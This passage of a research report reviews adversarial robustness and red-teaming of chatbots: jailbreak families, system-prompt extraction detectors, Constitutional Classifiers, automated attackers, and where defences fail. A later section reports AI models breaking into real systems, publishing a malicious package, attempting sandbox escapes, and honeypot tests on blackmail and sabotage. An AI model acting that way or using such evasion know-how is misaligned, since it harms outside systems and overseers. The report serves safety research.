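min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in S ]

The formula includes only changes in S, so training does not optimize the model to resist others. If S contains several kinds of change, the program that looks for the worst one must divide a fixed computing budget among them, so it can search each kind less.

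### Two kinds of change to an image

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one image classifier can resist several kinds of attack at once. An attacker might alter every pixel very slightly, alter a few pixels a lot, or rotate and shift the whole picture. Earlier work had found that training against one of these sometimes made a classifier more vulnerable to another.

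They explain the conflict with a simple artificial task, shown here with invented numbers. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or add up the weak ones. The first attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04. The second may change any of the features by a total of at most 2.

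| The classifier relies on | No attack | Small change everywhere | Total change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A classifier that uses both kinds of feature still can't resist both attacks. Suppose the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones point to +1. Either the label is +1 and the second attacker reversed the strong feature, or the label is −1 and the first attacker shifted all the weak ones. The altered input looks the same in both cases. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in this task every classifier has an average error of at least one half across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

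Results on real images are less extreme. Using two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, the researchers trained classifiers on the most damaging of several kinds of change to each picture. These classifiers usually made 5 to 10% more errors on each kind than a specialist trained on that kind alone. As in the earlier example of two sources, the mixture works as insurance, since a specialist typically offers no guarantee against the other kinds. Running two specialists side by side may not help, because the pair can fail to resist either attack.

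The worst result came from training on three kinds of noise in the digits, where accuracy under attack was only about 50%. This was partly due to *gradient masking*, in which training obscures the information that an attack program uses to search for damaging changes. The classifier seemed to resist two of the three kinds of noise until the researchers tried attacks that did not need this information. An apparent gain from varied training may therefore only mean that the test's attacks have stopped working properly. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), adds that some of Tramèr and Boneh's figures may still be too favourable, because the two researchers do not mention restarting their attacks from different random points.

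A classifier trained on each kind of change separately can still be vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh found that a weakened rotation combined with weakened noise did more damage than either at full strength. Combining two kinds of noise gave the attacker no such advantage on the photographs. Resistance to individual attack families is therefore weak evidence of resistance to their combinations, unless those have been tested too.

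All of these attacks were known during training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test from attacks that the defences had not been trained on, four of them newly designed, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection. A later version, with Kaufmann as first author, expanded the test to eighteen new attacks and identified several training methods that improved resistance to unseen attacks. Some transfer is therefore possible for images, but training on one standard kind of change doesn't reliably produce it.

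### Questions written to fool a model

Nobody can list all the permitted changes to a sentence, so researchers have asked people to find inputs that make a model fail. In *adversarial data collection*, people see a model's answers as they work and try to write questions it gets wrong. Developers then train on those questions, hoping the model will stop relying on superficial patterns.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this in 2021 in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned writers to compose questions either to fool a model or in the ordinary way. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but worse on a broad range of question sets from other sources. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the collection method caused the difference. The adversarial questions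 evidently prepared the models for similar questions, as the relevance-first position would predict.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion the same year in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their models had to decide whether one statement follows from another. Writers tried to fool a model over 20 rounds, and the researchers improved it between rounds by training it on the earlier examples. Models trained on the resulting data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on ordinary examples.

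They argue that the number of rounds is what matters. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and one is much easier to find than the rest. If the model never changes, most writers will exploit that one, and the training set will fill with near-copies of the same trick. If the developer retrains the model after each round, the trick stops working and the writers have to look for another. After twenty rounds, the set may cover all ten weaknesses. This fits the finding that the adversarial examples, all written for one task, were more diverse in wording and grammar than the ordinary ones.

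The two studies don't isolate the effect of rounds, though, because they differ in other ways as well:

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering questions about a passage | Judging whether a statement follows |
| Collection | A fixed model to fool | 20 rounds with an improving model |
| Scale | Large, with many writers | Many examples on a small set of passages |
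| Test | Adversarial sets and a broad range of others | One set curated by experts |
| Effect of adversarial data | Better on the first, worse on the second | 26% fewer errors |

The small set of passages matters most here because it let Wallace and colleagues cover each passage far more thoroughly than a developer could cover every topic. Their gain may therefore depend on a depth of coverage that would be impractical at full scale. A broad collection like the one Kaushik and colleagues used would have been a harder test for the 20-round models.

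### Leaving out a family of attacks

Researchers usually check for transfer in chatbots with *leave-one-family-out* testing. They sort known attacks into families, train a defence on all but one, and measure how many attacks from the missing family it stops. They repeat this, leaving out each family in turn, as Feng and colleagues did with kinds of failure.

The result depends on how researchers group attacks into families. In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort *jailbreaks*, attacks that get chatbots to break their safety rules, into seven types by mechanism. In one type, a program optimises a string of text using the target model's internal signals. In another, a second language model writes and rewrites the request. Others rely on persuasion, a gradual build-up over several turns, or specific weaknesses such as poor handling of some languages. Two attacks with different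 names can belong to the same type, so training on one and testing on the other is a mild test of whether resistance carries over.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, compared narrow and varied training on the same tiny budget. Their defence leaves the chatbot's own parameters alone. It strengthens or weakens the output of a fifth of its *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Each version learned from 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. In the varied version, the harmful ones came equally from three families: plain requests with no disguise, jailbreaks written by people, and jailbreaks optimised by a program. In the narrow versions, all 15 came from one family. The researchers then tried nine kinds of attack on five chatbots, with new prompts throughout. These are the averages:

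| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Alarming but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Three families | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Written by people only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Optimised only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |

Variety made no useful difference. Training on three families of attack and training on plain requests gave scores 0.14 points apart, and repeating the varied training with different random seeds moved its score by about as much. Training only on human-written jailbreaks beat the mixture on all five chatbots, though it made them refuse slightly more harmless requests. Perhaps those examples were more useful because each contained both a harmful request and a disguise.

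Training the defence on plain requests probably helped chatbots refuse disguised ones by strengthening an existing habit, much as training on a single mathematics problem brought out existing abilities. The undefended chatbots already rejected about 90% of plain requests, and Obidov and colleagues trained the defence to produce refusals modelled on the chatbots' own. If the defence did strengthen this habit, its success is little evidence of how it would work on a chatbot that has never learned to refuse, or against a kind of harm that the chatbot doesn't recognise.

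The nine attacks also have a lot in common. Six of them use a model's gradients to optimise a string of text, so five of the six attacks missing from the varied training set were close relatives of one that was in it. In the other missing attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Against that attack, the version trained on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.5% on average, compared with 93.8% for the version trained on plain requests and 92.3% for the one trained on optimised jailbreaks. Transfer was still good, but the choice of training family mattered more against this less familiar attack.

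### When the attacker can respond to the defence

A fixed set of attack prompts tests a defence against attackers who have never encountered it. Obidov and colleagues also ran two of the attack programs directly against the defended chatbots, so that each new attempt could build on the results of earlier ones. The chatbots rejected an average of 85.23% of these attempts. The version tested, which had apparently been trained only on plain requests, had rejected about 94.7% of the fixed prompts from the same two families. Allowing the attacker to adapt therefore nearly tripled the share of successful attacks, from about 5% to 15%.

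Results varied widely between chatbots. Rejection of the optimised attacks fell from 92.8% to 71.5% on DeepSeek-7B but hardly changed on Gemma-3-27B. The defended chatbots still rejected far more of these attacks than the undefended ones, which rejected only 59%. But a test with fixed prompts would have made the defence look considerably safer than it was, even though the adaptive attacks belonged to known families.

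### A cue that all the families share

The most impressive leave-one-family-out result comes from Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*, and some attackers try to make it reveal them. The researchers built a detector for these attacks, trained its main classifier on three families of them, and tested it on a fourth. Averaged over the four choices of which family to leave out, it caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms.

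The way the detector works largely explains this. It has three stages:

1. A text classifier reads each query on its own and blocks obvious attempts.
2. The system links each remaining query to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough. It adds up the similarities within each linked group and picks out groups with unusually high totals.
3. A small neural network examines how the queries in such a group are connected and decides whether the pattern looks like an attack.

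The neural network receives only the strengths and arrangement of the links, not the words. All four attack families send many related queries while searching for one that works, so a new family may give the network nearly the same input as the old ones. An ablation test supports this explanation. On attacks mixed into ordinary conversations, the first stage alone caught 69%, and adding the second raised this to 100%.

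Relying on such a cue is a sensible defence because, if an attack can't succeed without repeated probing, a detector of repeated probing will catch new versions as well as old ones. Its value depends on whether attackers can avoid the cue without making their attacks impractical. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection, and that their detector is less sensitive to heavily disguised or stylistically varied queries. The detector is also built on the assumption that all of an attacker's queries arrive in one session. The researchers think avoiding every detectable pattern would make an attack slower and less efficient, which is plausible, but they did not measure how much slower.

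They did run two adaptive attack programs against chatbots protected by the detector. These recovered the hidden instructions word for word in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. This is much better evidence than the fixed test. Still, the programs adapted to the chatbot's replies and were not designed to defeat a similarity check, so an attacker who knew how the detector worked might do better.

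The 99.98% figure is also based on fewer observations than it appears to be. Each test contained about 2,000 examples, but the tests covered only four families, and a developer wants to know whether a fifth would get through. If each new family had an 80% chance of sharing the cue, all four would share it about 41% of the time. A perfect record on four families is therefore compatible with a substantial risk that the next one will get through.

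### When covering one family uncovers others

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found much less transfer with twelve families of jailbreaks. The researchers studied detectors that look for signs of an attack in a chatbot's internal activity. One compares each new prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples, and flags patterns that are unusual for harmless prompts. They set its threshold so that it should flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

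On several chatbots, the detector almost completely missed one family of attacks, which adds an optimised string to a harmful request. To test whether the string was responsible, the researchers applied the attack to 850 different requests. On Llama-3, the detector caught 0.7% of the requests with the string and 96.9% of the same requests without it. The harmful content that may have helped the defence of Obidov and colleagues was present here too, but the detector evidently could not use it once the string was added.

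Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of the harmful examples in the bank with examples of the missing family. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. The size of the bank stayed the same, so the comparison directly tests what happens when a defender uses more of a fixed number of examples for one attack. Each cell shows the share of attacks detected with the control bank, then with the targeted bank.

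| Chatbot | The targeted family | The other eleven families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% → 70.6% | 55.5% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.9% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% → 100% | 55.9% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% → 32.4% | 41.7% → 9.5% |

On the first three chatbots, relevant examples nearly or completely closed the gap in detecting the targeted family that more ordinary examples had left. On two of them, detection of the other families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, the change didn't help with the targeted family and removed most of the protection against the others. A developer who had tested only the targeted family on Llama-3 or Vicuna would have reported a complete success.

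Part of the drop in detection may come from the limit on false alarms. New examples in the bank change the scores of harmless prompts as well as attacks, so the threshold has to move, and attacks that were just above it can end up below. The choice of threshold also makes detection rates hard to compare between studies. When the researchers set the threshold with a curated set of harmless instructions instead of real users' prompts, the same detector on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families, but it also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. With the threshold set on real users' prompts, it caught 57.0% of attacks.

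These attackers did not adapt, so even people using published jailbreaks could have exploited the gaps. However, the example bank belongs to one unusual detector, and new attacks might not displace old ones so easily in a conventional classifier with more capacity. The experiment shows that a defence can lose coverage of old attacks when new ones are added, so developers should retest every attack family after adding one.

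### One kind of harm in many disguises

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) are the strongest case for concentrating a defence on a narrow target. They were designed to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that defeat a chatbot's safeguards on nearly any forbidden question. The main concern was help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Someone trying to build such a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a method that keeps working matters more than one lucky success.

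The design covers a narrow range of harms but uses widely varied training examples. It begins with a *constitution*, a list of the kinds of content that are allowed or forbidden in the chosen field. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, including harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. Programs then vary these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Developers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

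The second classifier has an advantage over a defence that checks only requests. A request can take countless forms, but an answer that would help someone build a weapon has to contain certain information. The defender can therefore look for something that different attack families have in common, as with repeated probing in the case of hidden instructions. An attacker can still try to get the information in a disguised form.

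Before the research was made public, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. They were offered a reward for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, but nobody succeeded. That version refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run, so the team built a more practical one. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the new classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

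The version that held out for the most impressive number of hours was therefore too cautious for normal use. Anthropic later put a version of the improved system online for about a week and invited the public to attack it. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Getting through took thousands of hours of collective effort, so the defence wasn't a failure, but the result shows why the attacker's ability to adapt matters more than the number of attack styles in the training data.

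The successor, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026, responds to weaknesses of this kind. Its classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save computing, a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier. Anthropic reports that the system uses one-fortieth of the computing needed by a version that applies the heavier conversation-level classifier to everything, and that it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It also reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

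Supporters of depth and supporters of variety can both cite this system as evidence. Because only a few subjects were forbidden, the team could write detailed rules, generate many examples of each kind, and get thousands of hours of attacks on the same target. The team varied the wording, language and disguise of the examples because nobody could know which form an attack would take. Both papers come from the company that sells the chatbot, and neither shows how much of the protection came from the varied examples rather than from checking the answers or repeated testing.

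The results also don't show that classifiers trained on weapons would block help with fraud or stalking. A developer can write a new constitution and generate new examples with fairly little effort, but repeating the hours of attack testing is harder. If each of twenty harms needed 3,000 hours of testing, the total would be 60,000 hours.

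## How broad must red-teaming be?

Few developers have the resources for 60,000 hours of attack testing, so they have to choose which failures to look for and how long to spend on each. The right choice depends on what they want to be able to conclude if the testers find nothing.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a developer runs a trial, draws 3,000 of its conversations at random, and finds no failures. (The numbers in this example are the report's own and come from no source.) If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

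(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Like the earlier bound of 0.3% from 1,000 failed attacks, this one applies only to cases like those tested.

Now suppose that 1% of real use falls in a region that the trial left out, such as a language that none of its users spoke. The failure rate there could be anything up to 100%, so the bound for real use is

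99% × 0.1% + 1% × 100% ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all of this bound comes from the untested region. Running ten times as many tests of the original kind would lower it only to about 1.01%. Moving 300 of the 3,000 tests into the untested region would lower it to about 0.12%, though with slightly less confidence, because two bounds would then have to hold.

Breadth matters more against attackers than against accidents. A developer worried about accidents can mostly ignore a region of inputs that users almost never enter, but an attacker who knows the region is untested can send every request there. The developer then has no bound on the failure rate. Even if 300 tests there found no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1%, and an attacker making 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

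Random tests find rare failures slowly, so red-teamers search for them deliberately. They find more failures this way, but they can no longer use the results to put a statistical bound on the failure rate, because their attacks aren't a random sample. If a search finds nothing, the developer knows only that this method failed within this budget.

### Four ways to search widely

In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The simplest kind of reinforcement learning trains the attacker to write prompts whose answers get the highest possible average score. This usually causes *mode collapse*, in which the attacker finds one thing that works and repeats it. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker this way with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning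 method. It succeeded in 91.7% of 1,024 attempts, but those attempts contained only about three attacks with clearly different meanings.

One remedy is to reward novelty. In a method that Hong and colleagues published in 2024, the attacking program keeps a record of its earlier attacks and gets a bonus when a new attack differs from them. The developer has to choose the size of the bonus. If it is too small, the program still repeats itself, and if it is too large, the program may write unusual prompts that don't work.

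*Rainbow Teaming*, from the same year, uses a grid instead. Each row is a category of risk, such as fraud, and each column is a style of attack, such as role play. The search repeats these steps:

1. Take an existing attack from the grid and choose a cell to fill.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit that cell's risk and style.
3. Try the new attack on the target, and have a judge compare the result with that of the attack already in the cell.
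4. Keep the more effective of the two.

Each attack competes only within its own cell, so one very effective trick can't push out everything else. But the grid has only the rows and columns the developer thought of.

Beutel and colleagues, also in 2024, had a language model generate the goals. Each goal has its own test of success, and reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for reaching the goal in a way that differs from its past attempts. The method chooses the goal separately from the way of pursuing it, so the attacker cannot earn reward for variety by drifting away from the goal.

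Kwon and colleagues use a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its score:

π(y) = R(y) / Z

Z is the sum of the scores of all possible attacks. If there were only three attacks, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, an attacker that maximised its score would use only the first. A GFlowNet would use them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time.

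Nobody can add up the scores of all possible texts, and earlier GFlowNets became unstable because they had to estimate Z. Stable-GFlowNet avoids this by comparing attacks in pairs. It minimises

[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

Z cancels out. The expression is zero when, for example, an attack with twice the score is also twice as likely. The method skips pairs with nearly equal scores because the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward for gibberish, which the classifier tended to score at 0.2 or 0.3. When the researchers left out every safeguard against gibberish, the attacker found no successful attacks.

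To test how much each method had missed, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the target, a small Qwen model, to refuse the attacks that one method had found. They then attacked each copy with every method. The last three columns show success rates against the fine-tuned copies.

| Attack method | Distinct attacks on the original target | Success on the original target | After training on older GFlowNet attacks | After training on Rainbow Teaming attacks | After training on Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
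|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 4 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Older GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 22.5% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

Training on Rainbow Teaming's attacks cut that method's success rate to 1.8%, but Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 83.2% of the time. A developer who retested only with Rainbow Teaming would have missed this vulnerability. Training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cut the success rate of every method in the table to less than 1%.

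This is good evidence that a wider search finds weaknesses that a narrower one misses, but the table exaggerates how well the problem is solved. It counts only attacks, and a model that refused every request would also score zero. The rival methods' results come from the Stable-GFlowNet paper's own runs, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Stable-GFlowNet's lead also shrank on models it had not trained against. It found 134 distinct attacks on the original target, compared with 21 for a model given example attacks in its prompt, but on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B the figures were 90 and 78.

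Sampling in proportion to the score also does not test every weakness equally often. If an attacker can phrase one trick in a thousand equally effective ways and another in only one, an ideal GFlowNet will use the first trick a thousand times as often. Even a fairly long search could therefore miss a weakness that depends on an exact phrase.

### Why attackers narrow

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to build an attacker that could pursue any goal a developer described. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging success. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on one set of goals and tested it on another.

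The version of the attacker that the researchers selected succeeded in 85% of attempts on the training goals, up from 33.9% before training. On the new goals, it reached 29.4%, up from 20.9%, while a version trained against a different target reached 37.8%. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier. The researchers suspect the attacker begins to overfit after one pass.

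That conclusion is cautious, and the large gap between the two sets of goals may have other causes. A language model judged success on the training goals, while fixed programs judged it on the new ones. For some new goals, the generated instructions also drifted so far from the original description that no attack succeeded, with or without training. Adding a reward for diversity improved variety and success on new goals in one experiment, but made training collapse in another.

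Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety during training. In each of three runs, an attacker and a defender took turns learning for 12 rounds, with two updates for the attacker and one for the defender in each round. The attacker received a reward only for success. After each attacker update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and a separate model turned them into embeddings. The measure of variety was

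(average distance between attacks on the same request, after training) ÷ (the same average before training)

By the end, the three attackers had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety, while the success rate of their first attempts on the original defender had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of variety. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a short trial could have led to the wrong conclusion about variety.

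Part of the decline came from attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final figures to between 68% and 72%. The decision to stop came after Tava had seen that variety was low, so the exact values probably exaggerate the decline slightly. But the kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. Requests framed as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

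An attacker can evidently lose variety even when the defender doesn't change. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), kept the defender fixed in one run to test whether the narrowing depends on the defender learning to refuse old attacks, which could leave the attacker with fewer that work. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker that faced the fixed defender had kept 50% of its variety, compared with 89% for one whose defender kept learning. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. It is less certain whether a learning defender delays the narrowing, because there was only one run of each kind and the two attackers had already diverged before the first defender update.

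The reward for success is a more likely cause. In the run with a learning defender, the most common four-word opening accounted for at most 16% of attacks in updates 7 to 11 but more than 80% in the last four updates. The attacker had almost stopped testing other approaches, although in the last six updates they still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks with the common opening.

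A small advantage can do this because it compounds. If two kinds of attack started out equally common and each update multiplied their frequencies in proportion to these two success rates, the better kind would make up 89% of attacks after 12 updates and almost 99% after 24. Real training is more complicated than this invented example, and Tava did not test a different reward, so the explanation remains unproven. The follow-up also reuses the first study's setup and some of its data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

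### A strong guard and a different attacker

Narrow testing can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna-7B, an older chatbot with weak safety training, using two kinds of automated attack. One was a genetic search that recombined sentences from a fixed pool and put them in front of a harmful request. The other used a language model that read the chatbot's replies and rewrote its own prompt in response. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded over 300 attempts, three on each of 100 harmful requests.

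| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

A developer who tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard model and dropped the instruction, while one who tested only with the rewriting attack would have done the reverse. The guard model apparently classified the recombined sentences as an attempt to trick the chatbot and the rewritten requests as harmless.

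The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per harmful request, while the rewriting attack tried 24. That difference probably explains why rewriting did worse against most of the safeguards, but not why it did better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still stopped 81% of the rewriting attempts, but 78% failed even with no safeguard. The guard may have helped somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because the attacks on safeguards started from the best prompts found against the undefended chatbot and then searched further.

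Adding the rewriting attack would have made the test of the guard model only about 3% larger, measured in prompts. The developer would have learned far more from it than from another 24 prompts from the genetic search. Each rewritten prompt requires an extra language model, so the actual increase in resources would be higher, but a short test with an unfamiliar kind of attack still seems well worth running.

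Testing many harmful requests matters too. When the researchers repeated the genetic search on the undefended chatbot, it tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. If m is the number of attempts per request, a standard formula for correlated data estimates that 300 attempts carry as much information about the average success rate as

300 / (1 + 0.62(m − 1))

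independent ones. That works out at about 134 for three attempts on each of 100 requests, but only 16 for thirty attempts on each of ten. The readings from several hospitals showed the same pattern.

Even a wide range of separate tests can miss how safeguards behave together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined all the safeguards except the guard model. Based on the requests that had got past each of these six separately, 47% of attacks should have got through the combination, but 57% did when the genetic search targeted it directly. All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, although only 60% of the set had been refused by at least one safeguard acting alone.

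The experiments used old, small chatbots and single-turn attacks. The program that judged success gave a different result on about 5% of repeated judgments, which matters for the small differences in the table but not for the difference between 3% and 19%.

### What persistence adds

Some faults are hard to find in a broad sweep because finding them takes several steps. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each attempt has a 10% chance of making the next one. A tester who starts from scratch every time must make all three in a single attempt, which will take about 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who notices partial progress and builds on it will need about 30. A sweep that makes 20 unrelated attempts on each of 50 subjects also uses 1,000 attempts, but will probably miss such a fault in any given subject.

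Experts work in the second way, which is the main argument for giving them a few targets and plenty of time. The public test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fits this argument, since participants spent thousands of hours in total before anyone passed all eight levels. Tava's attackers show the same effect on a smaller scale. Before training, their first attempts almost never worked on the original defender, and a developer who stopped there would have judged it quite safe. After 24 updates, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on each of the 26 requests.

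A search can also stop too early without anyone noticing. On Llama-2, a chatbot that refuses much more readily than Vicuna, the genetic search succeeded on 15% of harmful requests without safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed then continued from those prompts in a search against one of the safeguards. When they tried the resulting prompts on the unprotected chatbot, 42% succeeded, so the first search had underestimated its vulnerability. The second search also had a more demanding objective, so the extra searching may not explain the whole increase.

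None of these experiments compared a few persistent experts with a broad sweep given equal hours, so they don't show how to divide a budget between them. But the rewriting attack exposed the guard model's weakness with very few prompts, which suggests that a developer could start with short tests of many attack families and requests, then have the experts pursue the cases where an attack almost worked. This would still miss a fault that shows no sign in the short tests.

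### Incidents that the audits missed

The most serious recent example of missing coverage is misconduct by the model itself, with no attacker involved. In an assessment updated in September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to find hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence they were real.

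Anthropic routinely audits its models before release, and it had already seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning. But it writes that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had covered this kind of misconduct, but never in the circumstances that brought it out, a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its limits. The incidents also took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a short test might have ended before the misconduct began.

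More random testing probably would not have helped. Anthropic found the first three incidents, spanning six runs, in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have an 88% chance of containing none of them. Once the company knew which circumstances to recreate, it could easily produce the misconduct. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

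Anthropic built two other tests. One checked whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary programming work, and the other was a simplified copy of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved in each test.

| Model | Hidden-text exercise | Attempted escape | Simulated Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
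| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The tests count different actions, so percentages can't be compared across columns. The rankings should still agree if one test predicts the next, but they agree only partly. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hidden-text exercises. A developer who had run only the Hugging Face test would have seen no difference between the models and no cause for concern.

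It is also unclear how well any of these results predict behaviour outside a test. In the hidden-text exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Another AI system was running the exercise and trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rate of harmful actions. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar circumstances arise in real use.

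The company is adding impossible tasks, exercises with several agents, and runs lasting thousands of turns. It says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is still an open research problem, and it expects the problem to get harder as models learn to recognise when they are being tested. It therefore no longer relies only on audits before release, and has added monitors that stop a training or test run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

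## Does good conduct trained in one setting hold in others?

Audits can miss misconduct in situations that nobody thought to test, so developers want good conduct to carry over to those situations without further training. Two findings differ on whether trained conduct carries over. When Anthropic trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, the model's misconduct in very similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. But Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code could start to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

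In a later experiment at OpenAI, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give false or unsafe medical advice, and it got about as much worse outside medicine as within it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two tests of medical answers, and by 0.27, 0.36 and 0.46 on three tests of general conduct.

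One hypothesis is that the effects of training carry over to new settings when it changes a general disposition, such as a readiness to deceive people, but not when it changes only the response to particular cues. Some researchers describe this in terms of characters, saying that a pre-trained model can imitate many and that later training makes one more likely than the rest. If they are right, the number of situations in the training data may matter less than what a model can learn from each example about why to behave well.

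### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The figures for Claude come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used three *honeypot* tests. These tests give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. In one, the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the employee responsible is having an affair, so it could try blackmail. In another it could sabotage research, and in the third it could frame someone for a crime.

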